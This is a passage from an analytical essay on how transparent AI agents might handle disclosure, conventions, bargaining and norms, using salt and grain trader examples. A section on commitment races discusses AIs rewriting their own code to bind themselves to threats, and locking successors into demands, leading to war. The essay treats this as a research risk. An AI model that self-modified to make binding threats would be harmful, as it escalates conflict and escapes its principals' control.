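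Sellers who foresee this will disclose straight away. The process can't stop early, because if everyone below some quality t stayed silent, buyers would pay them t/2, and those between t/2 and t would earn more by disclosing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits this *unravelling* result to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981.

If the same reasoning applies to source code, an agent that kept its code private would look as if it had something to hide. Good agents would show their code to distinguish themselves from average ones, average ones would show theirs to distinguish themselves from bad ones, and hardly anyone would need a costly signal. (Whether they would lose something valuable along with their secrets is a separate question.)

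### What stops the unravelling

Disclosure may cost something. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, analyse a seller who discloses only if the quality, minus the cost of disclosing it, is at least the price P that buyers pay for silence. If proving the quality of the grain costs 10, everyone below P + 10 stays silent. Their average quality is half of that, so

P = (P + 10)/2,

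which gives P = 10. Sellers below 20 therefore keep quiet and get 10. If the cost falls to 1, only those below 2 keep quiet. Cheap inspection thus brings disclosure close to complete.

In practice, buyers may not know what disclosure would cost a particular seller. He might stay silent because his goods are poor, or because he would have to reveal a trade secret. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a good deal.

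A seller may also have nothing to disclose and be unable to prove it. If half the sellers have never tested their grain, those with bad results can pretend they haven't either. Buyers will then pay about 41 for grain with no disclosed result, and every seller who knows his grain is worth less than that will hide his result. An agent could open its memory to show that it holds no test result, but that wouldn't rule out a copy of the result stored elsewhere.

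Better inspection does not help an agent that would be harmed by what the other side learns. The salt trader may be willing to accept as little as one sack of grain for her salt. If the grain trader reads this in her code, he can offer only one sack. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which someone who knows everything about the other party can leave it with no more than it would get by walking away.

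Code can also reveal where an agent is open to attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 makes a final offer, and country 2 can accept it or go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors check, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 could then attack that site whether or not there was a war. It won't attack without knowing which site is weak, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong one than it could gain by choosing the right one.

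A numerical example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so war is worth 70 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. If country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 20. It keeps 80 if country 2 is weak and gets 10 from the war if country 2 is strong, which averages 59. A safe offer of 70 would leave it only 30. So when country 2 is strong, they fight, and the war destroys 20 that they could have shared.

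If country 2, the strong country, admitted the inspectors, it would get an offer of 70, which is no more than it expects from fighting. Country 1 would then also attack the weak point. If country 2 lost another 15 in that attack, it would end up with 55. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, although it could prove that it has the stronger army.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side commit to a device that decides what to do and what to disclose based on the other side's device. Country 2's device could reveal everything only if country 1's device will leave the weak point alone and give a strong opponent 80. A strong country 2 then gets 80 instead of 70, and country 1 gets 20 instead of 10.

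They proved a folk theorem for such devices, which extends Tennenholtz's to players with private information. An outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and *interim individually rational*. The second condition means that each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others set out to punish it. Efficient outcomes that meet this condition can be equilibria, so private information need not cause inefficiency.

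As in Tennenholtz's proof, the players punish anyone who doesn't submit the agreed device. Here the players who do submit it also share their private information with each other. They hide it from a player they are punishing, because knowing it might help that player escape the punishment.

The theorem assumes that the devices bind, that each can respond to the others, and that the players have a common source of random numbers. It also assumes that disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold its private information but can't fake it. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, players had no way to prove what they knew, so the only possible outcomes were those in which nobody would gain by lying. Verifiable disclosure removes that restriction because players can no longer lie. The restriction can prevent worthwhile trades. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when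 a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, they may have no way of bargaining that secures every such trade.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that does what these devices do but doesn't need the other programs to be exact copies of it. Like Oesterheld's program, it simulates the others and, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating any further. A player might therefore gain a little by submitting a different program, but at most about 0.08 if the highest payoff in the game is 4 and ε is 0.01.

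In practice, the code itself may contain the secret. The grain trader can't set conditions on disclosing his lowest price if the salt trader has already read it in the grain trader's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could keep their strategies and private information in separate modules and show only the strategies. Or they could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other completely and report back only what both devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

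*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme for an inventor and an investor, using the trusted execution environments that also make remote attestation possible. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it. If the inventor explains it before they have a deal, the investor may use it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40. Under the scheme, each side has an AI agent, and the two agents examine the invention and bargain inside the sealed environment. If they split the extra 60 equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. If they can't agree, the environment deletes everything. The secret is safe only as long as nobody would gain enough from it to justify breaking into the hardware.

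People have started to use such arrangements. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes double-blind evaluations of AI models, including one with Singapore's AI Safety Institute that used a private set of test prompts. A sealed environment normally protects one user from the owner of the machine. To protect two users from each other, both must agree beforehand on the open-source code the environment will run. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) studies how someone can commit to a rule and run it without revealing it.

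So an agent can sometimes get a good deal without exposing a weakness it wants to hide. But conditional disclosure relies even more on premise 2 than the program game did, because the agents have to verify each other's private information and the box that guards it, as well as each other's rules.

### What reputation could still do

Agents that can inspect each other might still want a record of inspections. If one check of the grain trader's program costs 1 and 20 customers split the cost of the report, each pays 0.05. A customer could look up the report and confirm that the program now running is the one it describes. The report would be useless once the trader changed the program. Customers would also have to rely on whoever wrote the report.

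Somebody would also have to pay for the first inspection, though everyone would rather wait for someone else's report. The judges in Milgrom and colleagues' model faced a similar problem, because their record was useless unless merchants consulted it. They solved it by hearing appeals only from merchants who had asked about their partners before trading. Customers could likewise agree to compensate only those who had paid their share of the inspection.

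Reputation in the stricter sense, which rests on past conduct, could still provide evidence about facts outside the code. The salt trader can prove that the grain trader's program honestly reports its count of the sacks in his barn, but the count may be wrong. The program may also promise delivery by a mountain pass that floods every April. Twenty years of deliveries would give her evidence about his barn, his carts and his knowledge of the roads that she couldn't get from his program alone.

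A record also helps an agent sell what it knows. If the grain trader sells advice about which passes will flood, a customer who reads his memory to check the advice no longer needs to buy it. The trader could let the customer's agent examine the advice in a sealed environment, or point to the customers whose carts got through last spring.

Premise 3 is strongest here. Most costly signals exist because the audience can't check a quality directly, so agents that can easily check it have little reason to use them. An exception is an agent that can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness and has no safe way to make disclosure conditional. A country in that position might hold a military parade, which can show the size of its army without revealing where its defences are weak.

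Reputation would keep more of its function than display would, but that function would change. Agents would consult records to save themselves an inspection or to learn about barns and roads, and much less often to find out whether someone is honest. They could do this without caring what anyone thought of them, so even a society full of such records could have the thin sociality that the argument predicts.

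## Convention: choosing among many possible agreements

Suppose the salt trader and the grain trader have checked each other's programs and neither has a secret left to protect. They still have to choose among several deals that would suit them both. Human traders often make this choice by convention, such as one sack of grain for one sack of salt.

Under Lewis's full definition, each person follows a convention because the others do, expects them to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

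People can sometimes coordinate without a convention. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called an answer like this a *focal point*. Any other place would work as well if both went there, but the station stands out, and each expects the other to notice that.

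### Inspection makes more deals stable

By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, once the traders' programs can read each other, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each trader at least 1 is an equilibrium. Inspection therefore gives the traders many stable deals where they had none, but it doesn't determine which one they choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out this limit of folk theorems in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players can reach any efficient outcome of this kind, but they may have to agree on what would happen without a deal before they can agree on a particular outcome.

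One of these equilibria gives the salt trader 1.5 on average and the grain trader 3.5. In another, the grain trader always ships, and the salt trader tosses a coin to decide whether she does. They get 3 each if she ships, and she gets 4 and he gets 0 if she doesn't, so on average she gets 3.5 and he gets 1.5. The traders can't rule out either deal as wasteful, because no other outcome would be better for both.

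Suppose each trader chooses between two programs. The demanding program ships half the time against the yielding program and always keeps the goods against any other. The yielding program always ships against either of these two programs and keeps the goods against any other. The salt trader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Grain trader demands | Grain trader yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Salt trader demands** | 1, 1 | 3.5, 1.5 |
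| **Salt trader yields** | 1.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

She does better to demand if she expects him to yield, and to yield if she expects him to demand. Game theorists call this game *Chicken*, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If each trader is confident that the other will yield, both demand and get 1 each, the same as if neither program could read at all. In another equilibrium, which favours neither trader, each demands half the time. A quarter of their deals then end in deadlock, and each gets 2.25 on average.

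Those deadlocks arose because the traders guessed wrongly about which programs to submit. The programs read each other correctly, but by then it was too late to submit different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a similar example, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

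A clever program for the second assistant would insist on the second slot unless its opponent's code was just "always the first slot", in which case it would accept the first. If the first principal thinks she is probably facing that program, her best choice is to submit "always the first slot". The second principal may reason the same way about her and submit "always the second slot". The programs then choose different slots, and no meeting takes place.

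### Cooperative programs written by strangers

Some evidence suggests that programs need less convention than this. Several people have designed programs that cooperate with their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but programs of different designs might fail to cooperate with each other. Oesterheld examined this possibility in his 2022 note on compatibility.

He considered four designs. Three are DUPOC, PrudentBot and his own simulating program, which cooperates at once with a small probability ε. The fourth, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), needs to prove only that *if* it cooperates, the opponent will too.

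If PrudentBot's settings suit the simulating program, all four programs cooperate with one another, and every pairing is an equilibrium. CIMCIC and the simulating program are the easiest pair to understand. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move, so it cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC can prove this, which is its condition for cooperating, so both programs cooperate.

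DUPOC needs Löb's theorem again. If there is a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, DUPOC will find it and cooperate. The simulating program will then cooperate as well, because it copies DUPOC whenever it doesn't cooperate outright. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate. (Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on the length of proofs.)

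A trader that relies on formal proof can trade with one that relies on simulation, even if their programmers never agreed on a standard. This counts against the need for convention.

There are two exceptions. The program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself defects against all four, and they defect in return, apart from the simulating program's occasional unconditional cooperation. PrudentBot must prove that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, so it can also fail with the simulating program, which sometimes cooperates even then. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test to require proof only that the opponent would defect with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.01, the simulating program defects against a constant defector 99% of the time. With θ at 0.995, PrudentBot can't prove what it needs to, so it defects, and the simulating program copies the defection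 in 99 cases out of 100. PrudentBot's owner gets 1.03 on average and the other trader gets 0.99. With θ at 0.99 or lower, both would have got 3.

Whoever sets θ therefore has to guess which ε other people use, and a customary value would help. More importantly, all four designs are meant to produce the same outcome, in which both players cooperate outright. If two programs each looked for proof that the other would accept 1.5, neither would find it, and both would keep their goods.

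### Enforcing a deal and choosing one

A court can hold the grain trader to the price in his contract, but the traders have to decide what price to write there. Reading code can do the court's job better than any court, since it can rule out a breach in advance. It doesn't do the traders' part. (Merging into a single agent would leave them to bargain over how much weight each one's aims should have.)

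Inspection does help with haggling. People bluff about the lowest price they would accept, and some good deals fail as a result. If each trader can see that the other would accept anything above 1, neither can bluff. But they learn only the range of acceptable deals, and they still have opposite preferences about where in that range to settle.

A defender of the argument can reply that superintelligent agents would work out which deal was fair and agree on it at once. This is quite plausible in the traders' Prisoner's Dilemma, because the traders are in identical positions and 3 each is the only efficient deal that treats them alike. Two copies of one agent would have even less reason to disagree.

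Most bargainers aren't so similar. Suppose the traders have 100 sacks of grain to divide, each sack is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and neither gets anything if they can't agree. The salt trader has room for only 50 sacks. Two well-known theories of bargaining recommend different divisions:

- John Nash's solution, from 1950, maximises the two players' gains multiplied together. Here that means 50 sacks each, because 50 × 50 is the largest product possible.
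- Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution, from 1975, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. She could have hoped for 50 sacks and he for 100, so each gets two-thirds of that, or about 33 for her and 67 for him.

If her program insists on Nash's division and his on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they demand about 117 sacks between them and get none.

More intelligence wouldn't obviously settle this, because neither theory rests on a mistake. Both solutions waste nothing, treat players in identical positions alike, and don't depend on the units used to measure a player's gains. Nash added the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen should change nothing. With unlimited storage, the traders would have split the grain equally. Her small barn rules out only deals that give her more than half, so by Nash's principle they should still split it equally.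 Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this principle with another, that a player should never end up worse off because the possible deals improve in that player's favour, as can happen under Nash's solution. Each solution is the only one that satisfies its own set of principles, so no solution satisfies both sets.

Superintelligent agents might find an argument that decides between the two theories. But each trader has a stake in which argument wins, and either may have committed to a division before hearing the other's case. They could toss a coin to choose between the theories if they agreed that these were the right two and that the coin should be fair.

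The salt trader can reduce the loss from a disagreement about what is fair. If she thinks 50 sacks each is fair and he demands 67, her program could accept with a probability just under 75%. He would then get slightly less than 50 sacks on average, so he would gain nothing by demanding too much on purpose. If he sincerely thinks 67 is fair, they still trade about three times in four, whereas two programs that each insisted on their own split would never trade. On average, they still lose about 25 of the 100 sacks.

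### Racing to commit

Agents that disagree about the division also have a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by the consequences of their actions, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would now leave it worse off, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel before learning that the other has done so, and if both do, they crash.

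The order that matters here is the one in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that has read its rival's commitment has to adapt to it, so an agent may prefer to commit before reading. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution as the threshold. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

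Humans have some protection from this because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have kept it up. An AI could make such a threat binding by altering its code, and others could confirm the change by inspecting the code. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also argues that readable decision procedures may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. The abilities that solve the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore make Chicken more dangerous.

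Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligent agents, which might be expected to foresee the crash, may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. They would benefit as a group from thinking longer first, but each benefits from committing sooner. To the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people today, he answers that people have reputations to protect, and that this may restrain AIs less. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. Another forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could keep slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

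A race requires a period in which an agent can bind itself but can't yet see what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has locked in, so both may have made the demand before either finds out. Faster inspection would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't help two agents that had bound themselves long before they met.

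### Making disagreement cheaper

Agents that can't be sure of agreeing may still be able to make a failure to agree less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change *safe* if it is certain to leave nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have played.

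In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can either send the army to demand the desert or only defend the country's present borders. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

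If both send their armies, there is a war. The countries could instead send only their leaders to make their demands, but a country that did this alone would risk invasion. So each country gives its representative an instruction that applies only if the other country has given the same one. The representatives must leave the armies at home and treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as a war. A country could arrange this by paying its representative according to the table above.

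The representatives now face the same choice as before, with the same numbers, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, two leaders argue there instead of going to war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth what it was before. Suppose each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game. War would then have broken out one time in 16, and avoiding it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries didn't need to know those odds, and they would also have gained if war had been much more likely.

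Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the countries don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won the desert.

They may still have to choose among several safe improvements. Suppose the salt trader and the grain trader use negotiators who demand or yield as before and treat deadlock as worth 1 each. The traders could arrange in advance that a deadlock will lead to a trade anyway, which could give them 3 each, or 3.5 to one and 1.5 to the other. All of these are safe improvements on 1 each, so the traders have the same disagreement as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever improvement the other side wants and still do better than with none.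 If the game is symmetric, they think the players might settle on a symmetric improvement as a focal point in Schelling's sense.

Making conflict less harmful may also tempt people to demand more. If Aliceland knows that a clash will do it no harm, it could instruct its representative to demand the desert every time. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept a safe improvement only if they can verify that it hasn't led the other side to demand more. How to define that condition exactly is an open question.

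Safe improvements aren't available in every game. In a scheme studied by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, players commit to actions and payments that depend on the result of a symbolic version of their game, then play that version. Across 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, adding payments to this scheme made safe improvements much more frequent and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could use them to shift the gains from one to the other.

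One of their schemes uses an outside gambler. Two players in a game of Chicken get −9 each if they crash and a combined 6 in every other outcome. They play the game symbolically and sell the gambler a ticket that pays 24 if both refuse to swerve. If that happens, they avoid the real crash, collect a combined 6 and pay the gambler 24, which leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. Their incentives are therefore unchanged, but they keep the price of the ticket. In the equilibrium where each refuses to swerve one time in six, the ticket pays out one time in 36, so it is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the gambler pays that much, the players' average combined payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game can give them.

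DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players would choose such schemes for themselves, given their beliefs about which program the other will submit. In their version, each program contains a default program. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs renegotiate. Each specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, which may depend on the other program, and a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from those in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand.

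They prove that players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. The two principals who want to meet would each be guaranteed 1, the value of the third slot. That is better than the 0 they get if they clash, but a coin toss between the first two slots would give them 2 each on average, and nothing guarantees that they will agree to it. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that each program can read the other's code exactly.

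The guarantee is useless in the traders' Prisoner's Dilemma. If the salt trader ships and the grain trader keeps his goods, she gets 0 and he gets 4. This outcome is efficient because every other outcome gives him less. The theorem therefore guarantees her only a payoff of at least 0, which is less than the 1 she can already secure by keeping her salt.

Even where the guarantee is useful, both programs have to use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the players don't care which rule they use, because each can adjust its list of acceptable outcomes to fit the rule. They compare choosing a rule to agreeing on a programming language. Lewis thought conventions solve coordination problems like this one, where the players' interests don't conflict.

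### How a convention can form without a planner

If agents need shared rules like this, they may be able to develop them without anyone's direction. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, the experimenters picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see what it and its partners had chosen in its last five interactions, and the resulting scores. The instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

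At first the agents mostly failed to match, and several names were about equally popular. Then one name quickly spread to every agent. Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a shared name by round 15, while those running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 names.

Some names won more often than others. When the list was the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. The letter A seems to have been a focal point, as Grand Central Station was for Schelling's respondents. But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is consistent with chance. By the third interaction they picked it about 56% of the time,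 and groups then tended to settle on it. This happened because the agents reacted differently to the same run of successes and failures when the two letters were swapped.

The experimenters also added agents that always used a rival name, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed depended on the model and on which name the group was using. In one case 2% was enough, and in another it took 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

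Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions were spontaneous. They say the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the last name that matched, which makes further matches more likely. They also suspect that the models had learned the game from their training data. When they gave the instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy.

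Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the rule about matched names is standard in such experiments and applies only within a pair. When they asked the models how many opponents they had, every model answered one. Following the advice to stick with a first success would have made it harder for the group to agree, because different pairs succeed with different names. Agents following a memorised script also would not have let a minority overturn an established name. This is a good answer to the claim that the models simply recited a known result. The models may still have used what they had learned about coordination from human writing, but people who form conventions do that too.

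These agents could not read each other's code. If they could, one agent could predict which name its partner would choose and match it the first time. But if both tried this, each would be waiting for the other's choice. Agents that can retry quickly and without penalty could choose at random, and with ten names they would match after ten attempts on average. If they have only one attempt, they need a rule about which of them copies the other, and any such rule works as long as both already follow it.

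## Norms: shared rules and their enforcement

Following a norm can mean giving up a gain. An honest grain trader, for example, throws out mouldy sacks that he could have hidden under the sound ones and sold. Agents that could read each other's code would detect a plan to cheat like this in advance, so they might not need a rule against it.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives four conditions for a social norm to exist. Take the rule that grain traders must not mix mouldy grain with sound. It is a norm if enough of them meet these conditions:

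- *Contingency*: they know the rule and know that it applies when they sell grain.
- *Empirical expectations*: they expect enough other traders to follow it.
- *Normative expectations*: they believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and perhaps that others may punish them if they don't.
- *Conditional preference*: they prefer to follow the rule if they have these expectations, but not otherwise.

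A norm differs from a private disposition because people's preference for following it depends on what they expect of others. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to, but she would not ask for a salary that matched her education if she expected her co-workers to ask for salaries based on seniority. Moral rules can bind someone even if they expect nobody else to follow them. Laws are written down and carry formal penalties, whereas people enforce social norms by gossip, open criticism or shunning, and sometimes not at all. Conventions, like norms, depend on what others do, but following one rarely conflicts with self-interest.

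A norm can affect people's conduct even when nobody follows it. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book, describes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing food and returning favours. To avoid these obligations, they hunted alone and in secret, and mended leaking roofs at night before a neighbour could offer help that they would have to repay.

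Bicchieri argues that a norm turns a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose a trader who keeps their own goods while the other ships loses 2 through guilt or disapproval, but loses nothing if both keep their goods, because neither has let the other down. If that loss is larger than the gain from cheating, each trader does best by doing what the other does.

| | Grain trader ships | Grain trader keeps |
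|---|---|---|
| **Salt trader ships** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Salt trader keeps** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

She now does better to ship if he ships, but she should still keep her salt if he keeps his grain. If she thinks he will ship with probability p, her expected payoff is 3p from shipping and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from keeping, so she should ship if p is more than 1/2. The norm therefore works only if each trader thinks the other will probably follow it.

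In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) describes how people can carry a norm into a setting where nobody enforces it. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. In similar experiments about paying for something everyone will share, about 90% contribute nothing once they have some experience. Binmore thinks the games first remind players of everyday situations where others would punish a cheat, and that the players then learn nobody will punish them here. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger tried such a game with the Orma of East Africa, her assistants recognised it at once as *harambee*, the village custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. The players gave generously, although the game had none of the penalties villagers face for not giving.

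### A rule in every agent's code

Suppose every grain trader's program contained the rule against mixing mouldy grain with good grain. A defender of premise 3 would say this replaces the norm, but it could also be the norm in a new form. Which is right depends on what else the programs do.

If one developer had installed the same rule in all the agents, each might follow it even in a market full of cheats. On Bicchieri's account, this would be a shared habit, like brushing their teeth.

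DUPOC is closer to following a norm, because it ships only if it can prove that the other program will ship. The proof takes the place of an empirical expectation. But DUPOC has nothing like a normative expectation, and its decision doesn't depend on how the other program treats anyone else.

Suppose the programs also refuse to deal with anyone who cheats a third party, and the traders submit these programs because they know the others will check for them. The traders then expect one another to follow the rule and hold one another to it, so they have a norm, which is written in their code.

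Inspection would make it easier to tell a norm from a habit. Bicchieri points out that a man who always tells the truth may never have considered whether he would still do so if everyone else lied. Anyone with a copy of a truthful program could test whether it would stay truthful by running it in a simulated market where all the other agents lie.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that self-interest alone would lead transparent agents to adopt a conditional rule. He compared two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits it most at the time, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If everyone is transparent, constrained maximisers get 3 with each other and 1 with straightforward maximisers, who get 1 with everybody.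 A self-interested agent would therefore do better to become a constrained maximiser. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the argument as the claim that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards those who share it, and then rational to act on it.

Gauthier also worked out how far this holds for agents that are only partly transparent. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own while the other sees through it. With the traders' payoffs, a constrained maximiser gets on average

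1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,

and a straightforward maximiser gets

1 + 3rq.

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r), where p is the chance that they recognise each other, q is the chance that a cheat fools them, and r is their share of the population. So p must be more than twice q when they make up half the population, and more than six times q when they make up a tenth.

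So constrained maximisers struggle to get started among agents that all defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but objects that the argument may work only for a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, each agent's best choice depends on what the rest choose. Programs face the same problem, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

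*Translucent Players* (2016) uses a different model, in which each player believes that others would detect a change of mind with probability α. Suppose the salt trader intends to ship and expects the grain trader to ship too, but thinks he would keep his grain if he saw her change her mind. By the same arithmetic as for reputation, shipping is better for her if α is more than 1/3. But α is her own estimate, so she might cooperate because she overestimates how easily he can read her. Superintelligent agents would be less likely to make that mistake.

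### Binmore's objection

Binmore argued in *Social Contract II* (1988) that Gauthier was assuming what he needed to explain. He agreed that people would often gain by binding themselves, but argued that announcing a commitment does not make it binding. Something has to enforce it, and Gauthier did not provide this. Without enforcement, people can keep only self-enforcing agreements, or equilibria. Binmore later used the name "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the idea that people can reliably show each other how they are disposed to act. As evidence against this idea, he pointed to the many stories of successful deceit in any newspaper.

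Verifiable code can supply what was missing, at least for some promises. If the grain trader's program is short and his hardware reports what it is running, the salt trader can check the program instead of judging his character from his face. Their agreement also meets Binmore's test of being self-policing, because in a program equilibrium neither trader can gain by switching programs alone.

The objection still applies to whatever the traders can't verify. Gauthier meant a disposition that would govern all of a person's dealings with others, and a proof about one shipment covers much less.

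MacIntosh raises another objection, that cooperation can't be both voluntary and constrained. If Gauthier's disposition is a mechanism that the agent can't switch off, it makes the agent cooperate without giving it a reason to. If the disposition is a change in what the agent wants, the agent is pursuing its new preferences and nothing is constraining it. A locked shipping program fits the first description, and a trader that has rewritten its values to include its partner's payoff fits the second. Either would deliver the grain, so the objection matters more to Gauthier's claim about rationality than to premise 1.

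### Two rules about third parties

Punishing a cheat usually leaves the punisher worse off, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. Binmore thinks small communities solve this by also disapproving of people who fail to punish. For example, an insider who treats an outsider as one of the group risks losing his own place in it.

Rules of this kind also appear in Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, in which one player reads another's written strategy and then shares a sum of 60 or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applied the strategies. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

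| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators, unless they also share with selfish players | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | those who share with reciprocators and not with others | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | those who seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
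| Universalizability | those whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | those whose choices depend in a complex way on whom they face | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | 40.4 |

Glass scores an amount v as the natural logarithm of 1 + v, so extra money is worth less to a player who already has a lot. Sharing lowers the decider's score by about 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43.

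All the conditional strategies take from Selfish, but this does not keep selfish players out for good. Once they are gone, Generous does as well as the conditional cooperators, so it may spread. If a selfish player came back, it could easily exploit each additional generous player.

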